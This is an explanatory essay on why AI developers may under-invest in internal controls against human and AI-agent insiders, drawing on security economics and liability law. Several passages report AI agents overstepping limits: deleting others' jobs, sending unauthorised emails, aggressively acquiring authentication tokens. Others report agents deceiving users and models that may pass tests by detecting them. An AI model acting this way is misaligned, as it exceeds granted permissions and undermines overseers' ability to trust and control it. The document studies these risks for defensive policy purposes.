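# Under-investment in internal controls against insider and automated-agent risk at AI developers

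## Insiders, AI agents and internal controls at an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To do their work, they have to give staff and contractors access to things that could do serious harm if someone stole or tampered with them. Banks and drug makers have the same problem and manage it with internal controls, which are rules, systems or checks that a firm uses to prevent or detect harmful acts by people who work there. For example, a bank may require two people to sign for a large transfer, and a laboratory may count its vials every evening.

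AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, now do a good part of the internal work at AI developers. An agent can edit code, start a training run or delete files, often with permissions much like an employee's. The word "insider" therefore covers anyone or anything with authorised access, including employees, contractors and agents. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum addressed to the US government, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) start from an official US definition from 2012, which counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". They reduce it to authorised access plus a harmful act. This doesn't require intent, so an AI model qualifies. They point out that most of the government's existing insider programmes refer only to persons or personnel.

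### What insiders can reach

An insider starts with valid credentials and knows where things are, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes, while an outside attacker has to break in.

The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable thing that an AI developer's employees and the models they work with can reach. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds to the list of things within their reach the training systems, the company's code, its security controls and the safety tests it uses to judge whether a model is fit for release.

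Insiders can also use models that the public cannot. Developers use new models in-house before selling them. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than the company's best released model. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the usual safety filters, partly to find out how much harm a model could do.

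Few insiders have access to all of this. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between people who can query a model, people who can retrain it, and people who can access its weights, and they want developers to count the people at each level. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes access that ranges from the whole company to only a few teams or executives.

Delaney and colleagues sort the possible damage into three harms: sabotage, misuse and theft. Sabotage means corrupting the developer's own research or training, for instance by poisoning the next model's data or skewing a safety test. The damage can compound because each generation of models helps build the next. The TrojAI report cites press accounts of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Misuse means using a powerful internal model for something like developing a biological weapon or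 carrying out a large cyberattack. Theft means stealing the model's weights. A developer that discovers sabotage can retrain, at a cost, and one that discovers misuse can cut off access. But it permanently loses control of stolen weights, and the thief can remove the safety training.

### Preventing and policing

That difference affects which kind of control is worth buying. Preventive measures make a harmful act harder or less rewarding, while policing measures make the firm more likely to detect one and respond. A policing measure against theft of weights has mostly failed if it works a day late.

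For employees, a simple preventive measure is requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog rud.is, lists this as one of ten weight-security controls, alongside hardware security keys and limits on how fast data can leave the network. A simple policing measure is logging who opens which files and having someone who can start an investigation read the log.

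For AI agents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a preventive measure and a policing measure. The company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. A single policing measure can cover both human and AI insiders. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August document, quotes a plan to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

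Policing takes up reviewers' time and reduces privacy somewhat. Prevention takes a little of everyone's time every day, and the most from people with the widest access, whose time is the most valuable. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) includes an imagined case in which a lab's lead security engineer smuggles out a model's weights. The explanation given for this vulnerability is that systems locked down against insiders are cumbersome to work with. If so, organisations plausibly stay most exposed at the highest levels of clearance.

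### Employees and agents compared

An AI developer can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, much faster than it can hire employees, and the agents work faster than anyone can watch. This weakens controls that rely on human approval. Requiring a second signature protects a firm partly by slowing people down, but a reviewer who must approve hundreds of actions an hour will soon approve them without reading them.

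It is less clear whether agents have broader access than employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 as widely deployed in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators. Hardly any employee works in all four areas. But a developer doesn't have to give each copy of a model such broad access. An agent can work under permissions that are narrower, and need renewing more often, than a human engineer would tolerate. It is unclear how much useful work agents can do under those limits. If developers want agents to carry an engineering project from start to finish, the agents will need something close to an engineer's access.

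Vetting a model is a different kind of task from vetting an employee. A new employee comes with references, a work history and perhaps a criminal-record check. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where governments and companies need to act together, and Delaney and colleagues concede that even the best personnel security does not remove the risk from foreign spies. A developer vets a model by testing it, and can stage thousands of temptations and record each response, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But a model may behave well only because it detects the test. Testing also takes time, and developers are reluctant to delay internal use for it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's review before internal use is much shorter than its later reviews and consists mostly of discussion among the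 staff concerned. Model 2 did, however, go first to a limited set of uses with better controls.

The threat of punishment also works differently on employees and agents. An employee tempted to copy the weights could lose a salary, a reputation and possibly years of liberty, so logging deters that employee even on days when nobody reads the logs. An agent has none of these to lose. Its developer can shut it down or retrain it, but cannot count on that prospect to deter it as prison deters a person. Policing an agent therefore helps mainly by catching harm, and much less by deterring it. Deterrence still works on the employee who started the agent.

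Copies of one model also tend to fail together. When one engineer in a hundred is careless, the firm can replace one engineer. A hundred copies of a model share the same weights, and an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. This undermines checks that rest on a second opinion. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful change in ten. Two reviewers with independent blind spots will both miss one in a hundred. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and overlooks the same things, the figure stays near one in ten. (The same fact has a good side, since one correction to the model reaches every copy.)

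The comparison fails on motive, because an agent can do an insider's damage without having one. Delaney and colleagues ask about means, motive and opportunity for both kinds of insider, and exclude simple failures of ability. Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes harm that a model causes "inadvertently", which is much broader than the word's ordinary meaning but fits the incidents better. In one case that rud.is recounts, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and a second agent, started by the first, deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent should have removed only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake. The company learned of the agents only through the damage, and it cannot confirm this explanation because it has no record of what the agent did.

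An AI agent can cause harm through excess zeal as well as error. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and had been too aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a security exercise in which Claude's instructions falsely stated that it had no internet access, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise. The institute sees this as more than an honest mistake because the model continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

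Some recorded incidents are less innocent. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and engaged in some deception. The catalogue cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, but it is hard to treat every agent as merely clumsy given these cases. Error and zeal still matter when a developer chooses controls, because background checks and the threat of dismissal do nothing about them, while narrow permissions or a forced pause before a mass deletion work whatever the cause.

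### What counts as under-investment

A firm under-invests in controls when one more dollar spent on them would prevent more than one dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. A breach does not prove under-investment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a theft would do $500 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A control costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4%, preventing $3 million of expected damage a year, so the firm should buy it. A second control at the same price would cut the chance to 0.2%, preventing only another $1 million a year, so the firm should not buy it. The firm has then spent the right amount and still runs a 0.4% risk every year. Among 25 such firms over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 63%, even though none of them has under-invested.

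What a firm did before and after the loss is better evidence. The strongest evidence is that it never adopted a cheap, well-known remedy, because the remedy's cost and benefit can both be roughly estimated. Practice in other industries helps to show which remedies are well known. Apollo Research found that the chemical, biological, nuclear and aviation industries all restrict who may handle dangerous products inside the firm, whether or not the products reach a market. Ignored warnings are also evidence, but security staff warn about many things, and in hindsight it is easy to notice only the one that came true.

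A firm that lowers its standard to fit what it already spends is basing its risk tolerance on its budget, unless it can show that the old standard was a mistake. Slow detection suggests that a firm does too little policing, particularly when it learns of a problem from outsiders or from the damage. A firm that does not measure how often its controls fail could have set its spending at the right level only by luck.

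One reason a firm may spend too little is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot see how much care one takes. It arises at three levels. An engineer who skips a review, or gives an agent generous permissions to get the work back sooner, saves an afternoon while the employer carries the risk. Managers whose pay and standing depend on the next release gain from speed, while the owners, who cannot easily tell whether anyone reads the logs, stand to lose the value of the company. The gap is widest between the firm and the public. If $400 million of the $500 million loss in the example fell on strangers, the first control would save the firm only $600,000 a year against its price of $2 million, so the firm would reject it, and the decision would look sensible in its accounts.

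The part of the loss that falls on people outside the firm is an externality, and the model of a firm's spending depends on it. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially", though several of them work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers. An employer can discipline a careless engineer, and owners can replace a manager. The third gap, between the firm and outsiders, has no such internal remedy, which is why there is interest in reporting duties and liability.

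Four questions help to tell bad luck from under-investment in a particular case:

1. Which control was missing or weak?
2. What would it have cost?
3. Who bore the loss?
4. Who knew beforehand?

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test them. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them. The system for recording suspicious exchanges was also off, so measures for both preventing and policing misuse failed at the same time. The fix was probably cheap, since Anthropic already ran the same filters elsewhere. A later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, so nobody seems to have been harmed. If the lapse had led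 to a weapon, the public would have borne nearly all the harm.

The gap was open when Anthropic published its February risk report, and the company had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the danger in that period from "very low" to "low", and it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

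## Why a firm may spend too little on control

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out an economic model that helps show how far a firm underspends when it counts only its own losses. The model is of a firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, though Gordon and Loeb thought it could also guide the protection of other assets.

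### The Gordon-Loeb model

Let L be the damage that a breach would do to the firm, multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. Let v, the vulnerability, be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. By spending z dollars, the firm lowers that chance to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar lowers it, but by less than the dollar before. The firm chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

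(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The first part is the loss that the firm expects to avoid, and z is what it pays. Net benefit peaks when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives the first-order condition:

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

The definition of under-investment uses the same dollar-for-dollar test but counts harm to everyone. L counts only harm to the firm.

Calculating the best level of spending requires a formula for S. The simpler of the two that Gordon and Loeb use is S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. With β = 1, the best spending is z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, published an example in which v is 0.64, α is 0.00001 and L is $400,000. Then vαL is 2.56, its square root is 1.6, and the firm spends $60,000. This lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 64% to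 40%. The firm stops there, although a large risk remains, because spending another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

The other formula, S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect once it is very exposed. With the same α and L, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, where the information is already safe, or above about 0.7, where protecting it is too expensive to be worthwhile. In Gordon and Loeb's example of insider risk, a company is trying to sell one of its divisions, and so many people know about the sale that monitoring them all may be too expensive, even to achieve mild secrecy. A developer that gives thousands of people access to an internal model could likewise conclude that monitoring them is too expensive. It would do better to give fewer people access. Gordon and Loeb's analysis treats the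 threat as fixed, but they note that a firm can reduce it by restricting employees' access.

### The 37% ceiling

For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In the example above it is 23%. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) showed that this limit holds for any S that is log-convex in spending, which means that each dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before, or a smaller one. Independent safeguards work like this if the firm buys the best value first. For example, the first safeguard may stop half of all attempts, and the second, at the same price, a third of those that get through.

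Let Z be the best amount to spend and P the chance of a breach that remains after spending it. By the first-order condition, the last dollar removes a share 1/(PL) of the remaining risk. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original risk v was at least e^r times P, where r = Z/(PL). Rearranging gives Z ≤ vL × r × e^(−r). Since r × e^(−r) is largest at r = 1, where it equals 1/e, Z is at most vL/e.

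Without log-convexity, the ceiling no longer holds. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, yet the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition on the smoothness of S brought that figure close to 100%.

Suppose staff at an AI developer can reach the model weights by ten separate routes, each of which accounts for $100,000 of a $1 million expected loss. Closing a route costs $99,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected loss, assuming that a thief who finds it closed does not take another. The firm should therefore close all ten, spending 99% of the expected loss. Each closure removes a larger share of the remaining risk, from a tenth for the first route to all of it for the last. A developer that caps spending at 37% of the expected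 loss could leave several routes open against its own interest.

Thieves also respond to what a firm does. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who makes as many attempts as are worth the cost. This attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls below 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the threshold is about 9.5%. If it is worth a thousand times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%. They find that a firm facing such an attacker should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. The weights of a leading AI model are worth vastly more than it costs to approach an employee, so deterring a well-funded thief completely would take very strong controls.

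### Losses that fall on outsiders

The 2015 paper assumes that a breach also costs outsiders $400,000, as much as it costs the firm. With both losses counted, vαL is 5.12 and the best spending is $126,274. The firm considers only its own loss, which has not changed, so it still spends $60,000 and under-invests by 52%.

The table extends the example to larger outside losses. The last two rows are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's losses.

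| Loss to outsiders | Best spending, counting everyone's loss | Share of this that the firm spends | Chance that an attempt succeeds at the best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 100% | 40% |
| Same as the firm's | $126,274 | 48% | 28% |
| 10 times the firm's | about $431,000 | 14% | 12% |
| 100 times the firm's | about $1.51 million | 4% | 4% |

In the last row, stopping at $60,000 saves the firm about $1.45 million and raises the expected loss to everyone by about $14.6 million.

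Government economists have reached the same conclusion about security in general. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes "rational underinvestment" by private firms, which it attributes partly to the damage that spreads from an attack's victim to companies that do business with it. *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) likewise treats the harm attacks do to economy-wide productivity as an externality that gives governments a reason to act.

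### Which harms a developer pays for

An AI developer bears a much larger share of some losses than of others. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide security in the standard way into confidentiality (keeping secrets such as the weights), integrity (keeping models, training data and equipment free from unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). They argue that market incentives already protect availability, because an outage costs revenue and drives customers away. They think confidentiality is getting more attention but integrity gets too little.

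Theft of weights is a breach of confidentiality that hurts the developer directly, because it loses exclusive use of a model it paid a great deal to train. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the usual effects of the theft of valuable research: a competitor may use the findings, expected revenue falls, and investors are likely to demand a higher return because the firm has failed to protect something that others want. So even a developer that cared only about profit would have good reason to limit who can copy the weights. But its own loss would not include any harm the thief did to other people with the model.

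Damage to integrity varies more in how much it hurts the developer. If an insider makes the next model less capable, the developer has a worse product, and its ordinary performance tests will probably reveal the problem. Banerjee and Aarne regard this kind of sabotage as relatively easy to detect. But if an insider skews a safety test so that a dangerous model passes, the developer releases the model on schedule and earns money from it. The developer suffers only if the model causes harm and somebody traces that harm back to it.

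A firm's best level of spending depends heavily on how likely harm is to be traced to it. If the firm in the 2015 example would lose $400,000 when harm is traced to it, and the chance of that is one in five, its expected loss per breach falls to $80,000. This lowers vαL to 0.51, and the firm's best level of spending is zero.

Banerjee and Aarne begin with an imagined case from 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives secretly alter a leading American company's coding model. For nine months the model plants subtle flaws in software it writes for banks, defence contractors and government agencies, which then have to rewrite years of work. The scandal would hurt the developer badly, but the developer would bear only a small part of the total loss. With misuse, as in the lapse in Anthropic's filters for contractors, the public's share could be even larger.

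This contrast is weaker than it looks, because Banerjee and Aarne also write that companies face "similar reputational incentives" to prevent failures of integrity. They attribute some of the neglect to the lack of a shared understanding of the threats and of what good protection would involve. Better technical guidance might be enough if ignorance is the main cause, but it will change little if the developer knows what to do and would not recover the cost.

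### What customers cannot see

Good security improves a firm's reputation only if customers can tell it from bad security. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022) model what happens when they can't. An attacker first decides how much an attack will hurt firms and how much it will hurt their clients. Firms then choose how much security to buy and what fee to charge, clients choose a firm, and finally the attacker decides how hard to attack.

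If clients cannot observe security, the attacker targets only the clients, firms buy no security, and every attack succeeds. Clients value protection enough to pay for it, but they refuse because they know a firm could keep the money and buy nothing. When clients can observe security, they pay for it, and firms buy as much as a planner acting for firms and clients together would choose.

Security ratings from an outside company only partly correct under-spending on security. If a unit of security costs 1 in the paper's formulas and the attacker keeps everything stolen, attacks succeed half the time when clients can see a firm's security and every time when they cannot. If firms can buy a rating that adds 10% to the cost of security, attacks succeed about 65% of the time, and firms buy about half as much security as they would if clients could see it. No firm actually buys the rating, because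 the attacker shifts just enough of the damage on to the firms that they protect themselves without one. In the model, a regulator can raise security to the level firms would buy if clients could see it, either by setting a minimum standard or by making firms bear their clients' losses.

A company that buys access to an AI model can measure the quality of its answers, its speed and its price, but not how many of the developer's staff can copy the weights or whether anyone reads the logs. The theoretical model's extreme result, no security at all, is unlikely to carry over to AI developers, because insiders can rarely direct the damage so completely away from their employer and because employees, unlike the theoretical model's attacker, fear getting caught. The problem is worse at an AI developer in another respect. The theoretical model's clients would pay for protection if they could verify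 it, but many of the people whom a stolen or altered AI model could harm are not the developer's customers, so they cannot put pressure on it by withholding payment.

### What managers can measure

Gordon and Loeb treat the firm as a single decision-maker and acknowledge leaving out conflicts between senior management and the head of information security. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a reason to expect such conflicts. They consider an employer who wants several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may stop teaching creative thinking to drill the tested skills, and factory workers paid per item may wear out the machines.

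In their model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output. An employer who pays generously for the measurable part of the job will get less of the rest.

At an AI developer, test scores, release dates and revenue are easy to measure. The benefits of good internal control are harder to measure because they are mostly incidents that did not happen, and a year without incidents looks much the same whether the controls worked or nobody tried anything. A research manager whose bonus depends on the next release will therefore tend to give access reviews whatever time is left over. A developer that trains AI agents to finish tasks, and seldom scores them on whether they stayed within their permissions, should expect a loosely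 similar imbalance in the agents' behavior.

Besides weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating jobs, so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. A developer can do this by giving the controls to a security team whose pay does not depend on releases. But that team can't take over all of the care, because the engineer who starts an AI agent usually decides how much access it gets. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that when performance is hard to assess, employers can use constraints instead of rewards. A fixed limit on an agent's permissions is one such constraint, and it works even if the engineer has no reason to be careful. Their evidence comes from sales forces and franchised shops, so the strength of the effect in an AI laboratory is a matter of judgment.

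### Delay and racing

The purchase price of a control is often the smaller part of its cost. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights is cheap to set up, but every researcher who needs access then has to wait for someone else. If a developer had 2,000 technical staff, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, a control that wasted 1% of their time would cost $20 million a year, even if the software were free.

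In the Gordon-Loeb model, delay reduces the protection a firm gets for each dollar of total cost. In the 2015 example, if each dollar of purchase price adds a dollar in delay costs, the firm's best total outlay falls from $60,000 to about $26,000, half of it from delay. If delay adds more than $1.56 per dollar of purchase price, the firm buys nothing. A developer therefore has a strong reason to prefer controls that work in the background, such as logging, even where a preventive measure would stop more harm.

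A developer may reject a control that slows its research partly because it fears a rival will overtake it. The developer counts that loss in full, but for society as a whole it should largely cancel out, because being overtaken would mostly move profits from one company to another. Rejecting such a control is not always under-investment, however, since delaying valuable research can be a loss to everyone.

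Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the safety level the team chose. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

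In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can narrowly win by choosing slightly less than s − d, which gives it an expected value of about s − d. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower, where e is the level of enmity. The follower therefore prefers to undercut whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below d/e to stay in front. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If it is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose full safety and still stay in front.

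Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can raise the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Their model has one winner and one possible disaster, but real developers compete year after year, so a company could lose its place after a serious breach while the race continues.

Internal controls also differ from "safety" in the model because some of them help a firm compete. A leader whose weights are stolen may lose its lead, so racing gives a developer more reason to guard its weights. But racing also weakens the case for careful checks on safety research, because those checks slow the developer down and mainly benefit other people.

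### The case that developers already have reason enough

A developer's own losses may be large enough to justify strong controls without any concern for outsiders. Its weights and training methods are trade secrets of great value. This matters in the model because the shortfall depends on the size of the firm's own loss as well as on the outsiders' share. If the firm in the 2015 example stood to lose $40 million instead of $400,000, and outsiders stood to lose the same again, it would spend 69% of the best amount instead of 48%. (With outside losses 100 times its own, it would still spend only about 9%.)

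Investors punish breaches as well. Ahnert and colleagues cite research showing that, after a successful attack, shareholders lose more than the company's out-of-pocket costs. Governments are also becoming important customers. Banerjee and Aarne report that the value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A buyer that large can insist on inspecting a supplier's security, which partly solves the problem that customers cannot see how secure a supplier is.

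Firms can also spend too much on security. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) cites earlier work in which firms under-invest when their security also protects others and over-invest when it harms others. Over-investment could arise if one developer's stronger controls sent thieves to a competitor. Each company would then pay to be a harder target than the next, and some of that money would shift theft to other companies without reducing it.

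Nobody has published the values of v, α or L for any AI developer, or a reliable estimate of how much of the loss would fall on outsiders. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. Data from other industries can mislead because firms often invest after a breach, so higher spending often appears to go with more attacks. Gandal, Moore and colleagues explain this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, and had to use a special statistical method to correct for it in a survey of Israeli firms. Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes a real case. Gordon and Loeb also did not intend their model for catastrophic losses, the kind people worry about most with AI.

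The shortfalls of 52% and 96% therefore follow from the inputs and do not measure how much any actual developer under-spends. It is much safer to conclude that a firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little, as long as outsiders bear some of the harm and more spending would reduce it. Such a firm will tend to spend least where its own losses are smallest, so one would expect a developer to protect its weights better than its safety tests. If a developer protected both equally well without outside pressure, that would be evidence that something other than its own losses was affecting its spending.

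## How liability and insurance affect the decision to monitor

One way to make a firm take account of other people's losses is to make it pay for them. American law does much of this through vicarious liability, which holds a firm responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even against its express instructions. This liability is strict, meaning that the firm pays however careful it was. If the expected penalty equals the harm, the firm has good reason to buy preventive measures. However, strict liability can discourage policing measures such as monitoring.

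### The perverse effect of strict liability

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that monitoring lowers a firm's expected penalties by deterring some employees from wrongdoing, but also raises them by exposing more of the wrongs that employees still commit. If the second effect is larger, a firm that wants to save money won't monitor.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates this with a small numerical example, adapted here by doubling the number of wrongs and adding dollar amounts. Each wrong does $2 million of harm to outsiders and carries a $10 million fine if detected. Without monitoring, employees commit 10 wrongs and the authorities detect 20% of them. Monitoring costs $1 million, cuts the wrongs to 6 and raises the share detected to 50%.

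| | Wrongs | Share detected | Fine per detected wrong | Expected fines | Firm pays, with monitoring | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 20% | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring, same fine | 6 | 50% | $10 million | $30 million | $31 million | $12 million |
| Monitoring, reduced fine | 6 | 50% | $4 million | $12 million | $13 million | $12 million |

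At the same fine, monitoring costs $1 million and prevents $8 million of harm to outsiders, but it leaves the firm $11 million worse off. Raising the fine to $20 million per detected wrong increases that loss to $21 million, because the firm pays $40 million if it doesn't monitor and $61 million if it does. At the original fine, monitoring would save the firm money only if it cut the number of wrongs from 10 to 3 or fewer.

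Some monitoring deters enough wrongs to pay for itself, but the firm still buys too little of it. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from 10 to 4 but raises the chance of detection only to one in three. Each wrong does $2 million of harm, and the fine is that harm divided by the chance of detection, or $6 million. Monitoring then prevents $12 million of harm but saves the firm only $4 million in fines, so the firm would turn down a programme that cost $5 million.

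Arlen and Kraakman add that a firm's promise to monitor may not be credible. Believing that someone reads the logs is enough to deter employees, who often can't tell whether anyone does. Once they believe it, the firm gets the benefit without paying anyone to read the logs, and reading them would only uncover more wrongs the firm must pay for. Employees can work this out, so they have reason to doubt the promise. A promise to investigate is also hard to believe, because an investigation comes too late to deter the wrong under investigation.

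### A fine that rewards monitoring

In the last row of the table, the fine for a firm that monitors falls to $4 million, which is the harm divided by the new 50% chance of detection. The firm then pays $13 million and chooses to monitor.

Under what Arlen and Kraakman call a composite regime, a firm that fails to monitor, investigate or report pays a high default fine for each detected wrong, and a firm that does all three pays a lower one. The lower fine should not be zero, because a firm that could escape all liability by monitoring properly would ignore the harm that still occurred. It would take on too much risky business and skip preventive measures that courts had not required. Firms usually know better than courts which preventive measures suit them, and strict liability leaves that choice to the firm.

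The default fine has to be high enough to influence two decisions. Before any wrong occurs, the firm compares $13 million with the cost of not monitoring, so in this example the default fine must be at least $6.5 million. After finding a wrong, the firm compares the $4 million it would certainly pay if it reported with the risk of paying the default fine if it stayed silent. If the authorities would discover 80% of such wrongs on their own, a default fine of $5 million is enough to induce reporting. If they would discover only 10%, it has to be $40 million. An AI developer may be closer to the 10% case, since the only evidence of what an agent did on the developer's internal systems may be in the developer's own logs.

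If employees can't observe the monitoring, the default must also be high enough to stop the firm from announcing a programme without running it. In the example, this requires a little over $10.8 million, so the original $10 million would be slightly too low.

A court has to judge whether the firm monitored well enough, which is harder than adding up the harm. Arlen and Kraakman think this is manageable because the court only has to decide whether the firm left out a further measure that was worth its cost, and such omissions are often obvious. It doesn't have to work out the ideal programme. Where firms fear that a court will get this wrong, an all-or-nothing discount is risky, because a firm that expects to fail on reporting may give up on monitoring too. For such cases they prefer separate, partial discounts for monitoring and reporting.

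### Penalties that end the firm

Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, argue that a penalty severe enough to close a firm can weaken its incentive to monitor. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The conviction put the firm out of business and eliminated 28,000 jobs in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

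A firm can be closed only once, so if it can't hope to eliminate wrongdoing, preventing some of it may do little for its chance of survival. Suppose a firm worth $100 million closes after its first conviction, and each wrong independently has a 50% chance of leading to one. With 10 wrongs, the firm has a 0.1% chance of surviving. With 6, it has a 1.6% chance, so preventing four wrongs is worth about $1.5 million to the firm. If each conviction brought a $4 million fine instead, preventing the same four would save it $8 million. The threat of closure is a much stronger incentive for a firm that can go from one wrong to none, since that raises its chance of survival from 50% to 100%.

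Hamdani and Klement therefore prefer purely financial penalties, and would reserve criminal liability for firms where wrongdoing is pervasive. They expect the threat of closure to fail mainly in decentralised organisations where individual culprits are hard to identify. A developer that runs agents on very many tasks fits that description, and a rule that shut it down after a single serious incident could weaken its incentive to reduce other incidents. Theft of weights is different if only a few dozen people can copy them, because the developer could then realistically prevent every theft.

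Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, responds to Arlen and to Hamdani and Klement with largely empirical arguments. Even record fines seldom move a company's share price, and companies can absorb them as a cost of doing business. Companies rarely report their own misconduct, although the law already rewards them for doing so. Prosecutors and courts also give generous credit for compliance programmes that have failed. Coffee would grant leniency only for objective conduct that deters wrongdoing, and would direct more of the penalty at senior managers, for instance by cutting their incentive pay as a group. Coffee concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, mainly because nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

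Under the composite regime, careless leniency can let a firm pay less by faking compliance than by monitoring. If a court gives the $4 million fine to a firm that has a compliance manual but no real monitoring, 20% of the firm's 10 wrongs are detected and it pays $8 million, compared with $13 million if it really monitored. Higher fines alone would not answer Arlen's objection, since in the example they widen the gap between what a firm pays if it monitors and what it pays if it doesn't. The regime needs both large fines and a discount that is hard to get without real monitoring.

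Coffee and the economists still differ on what should earn the discount. A report to the authorities is an attractive kind of objective conduct to reward because it is easy to verify. Arlen and Kraakman would also give full credit to a firm that monitored well and found nothing to report. Without that credit, a developer gains little from the years when it reads its logs and finds nothing.

### When logs become evidence

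AI developers can record their insiders' actions in unusual detail, including every command an agent gives and often the reasoning it writes beforehand. US authorities can demand a company's records, and the company can't refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman describe how the government used the trading records of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, to identify possible illegal trading by an employee, and then found evidence against the firm itself in its documents and taped telephone calls.

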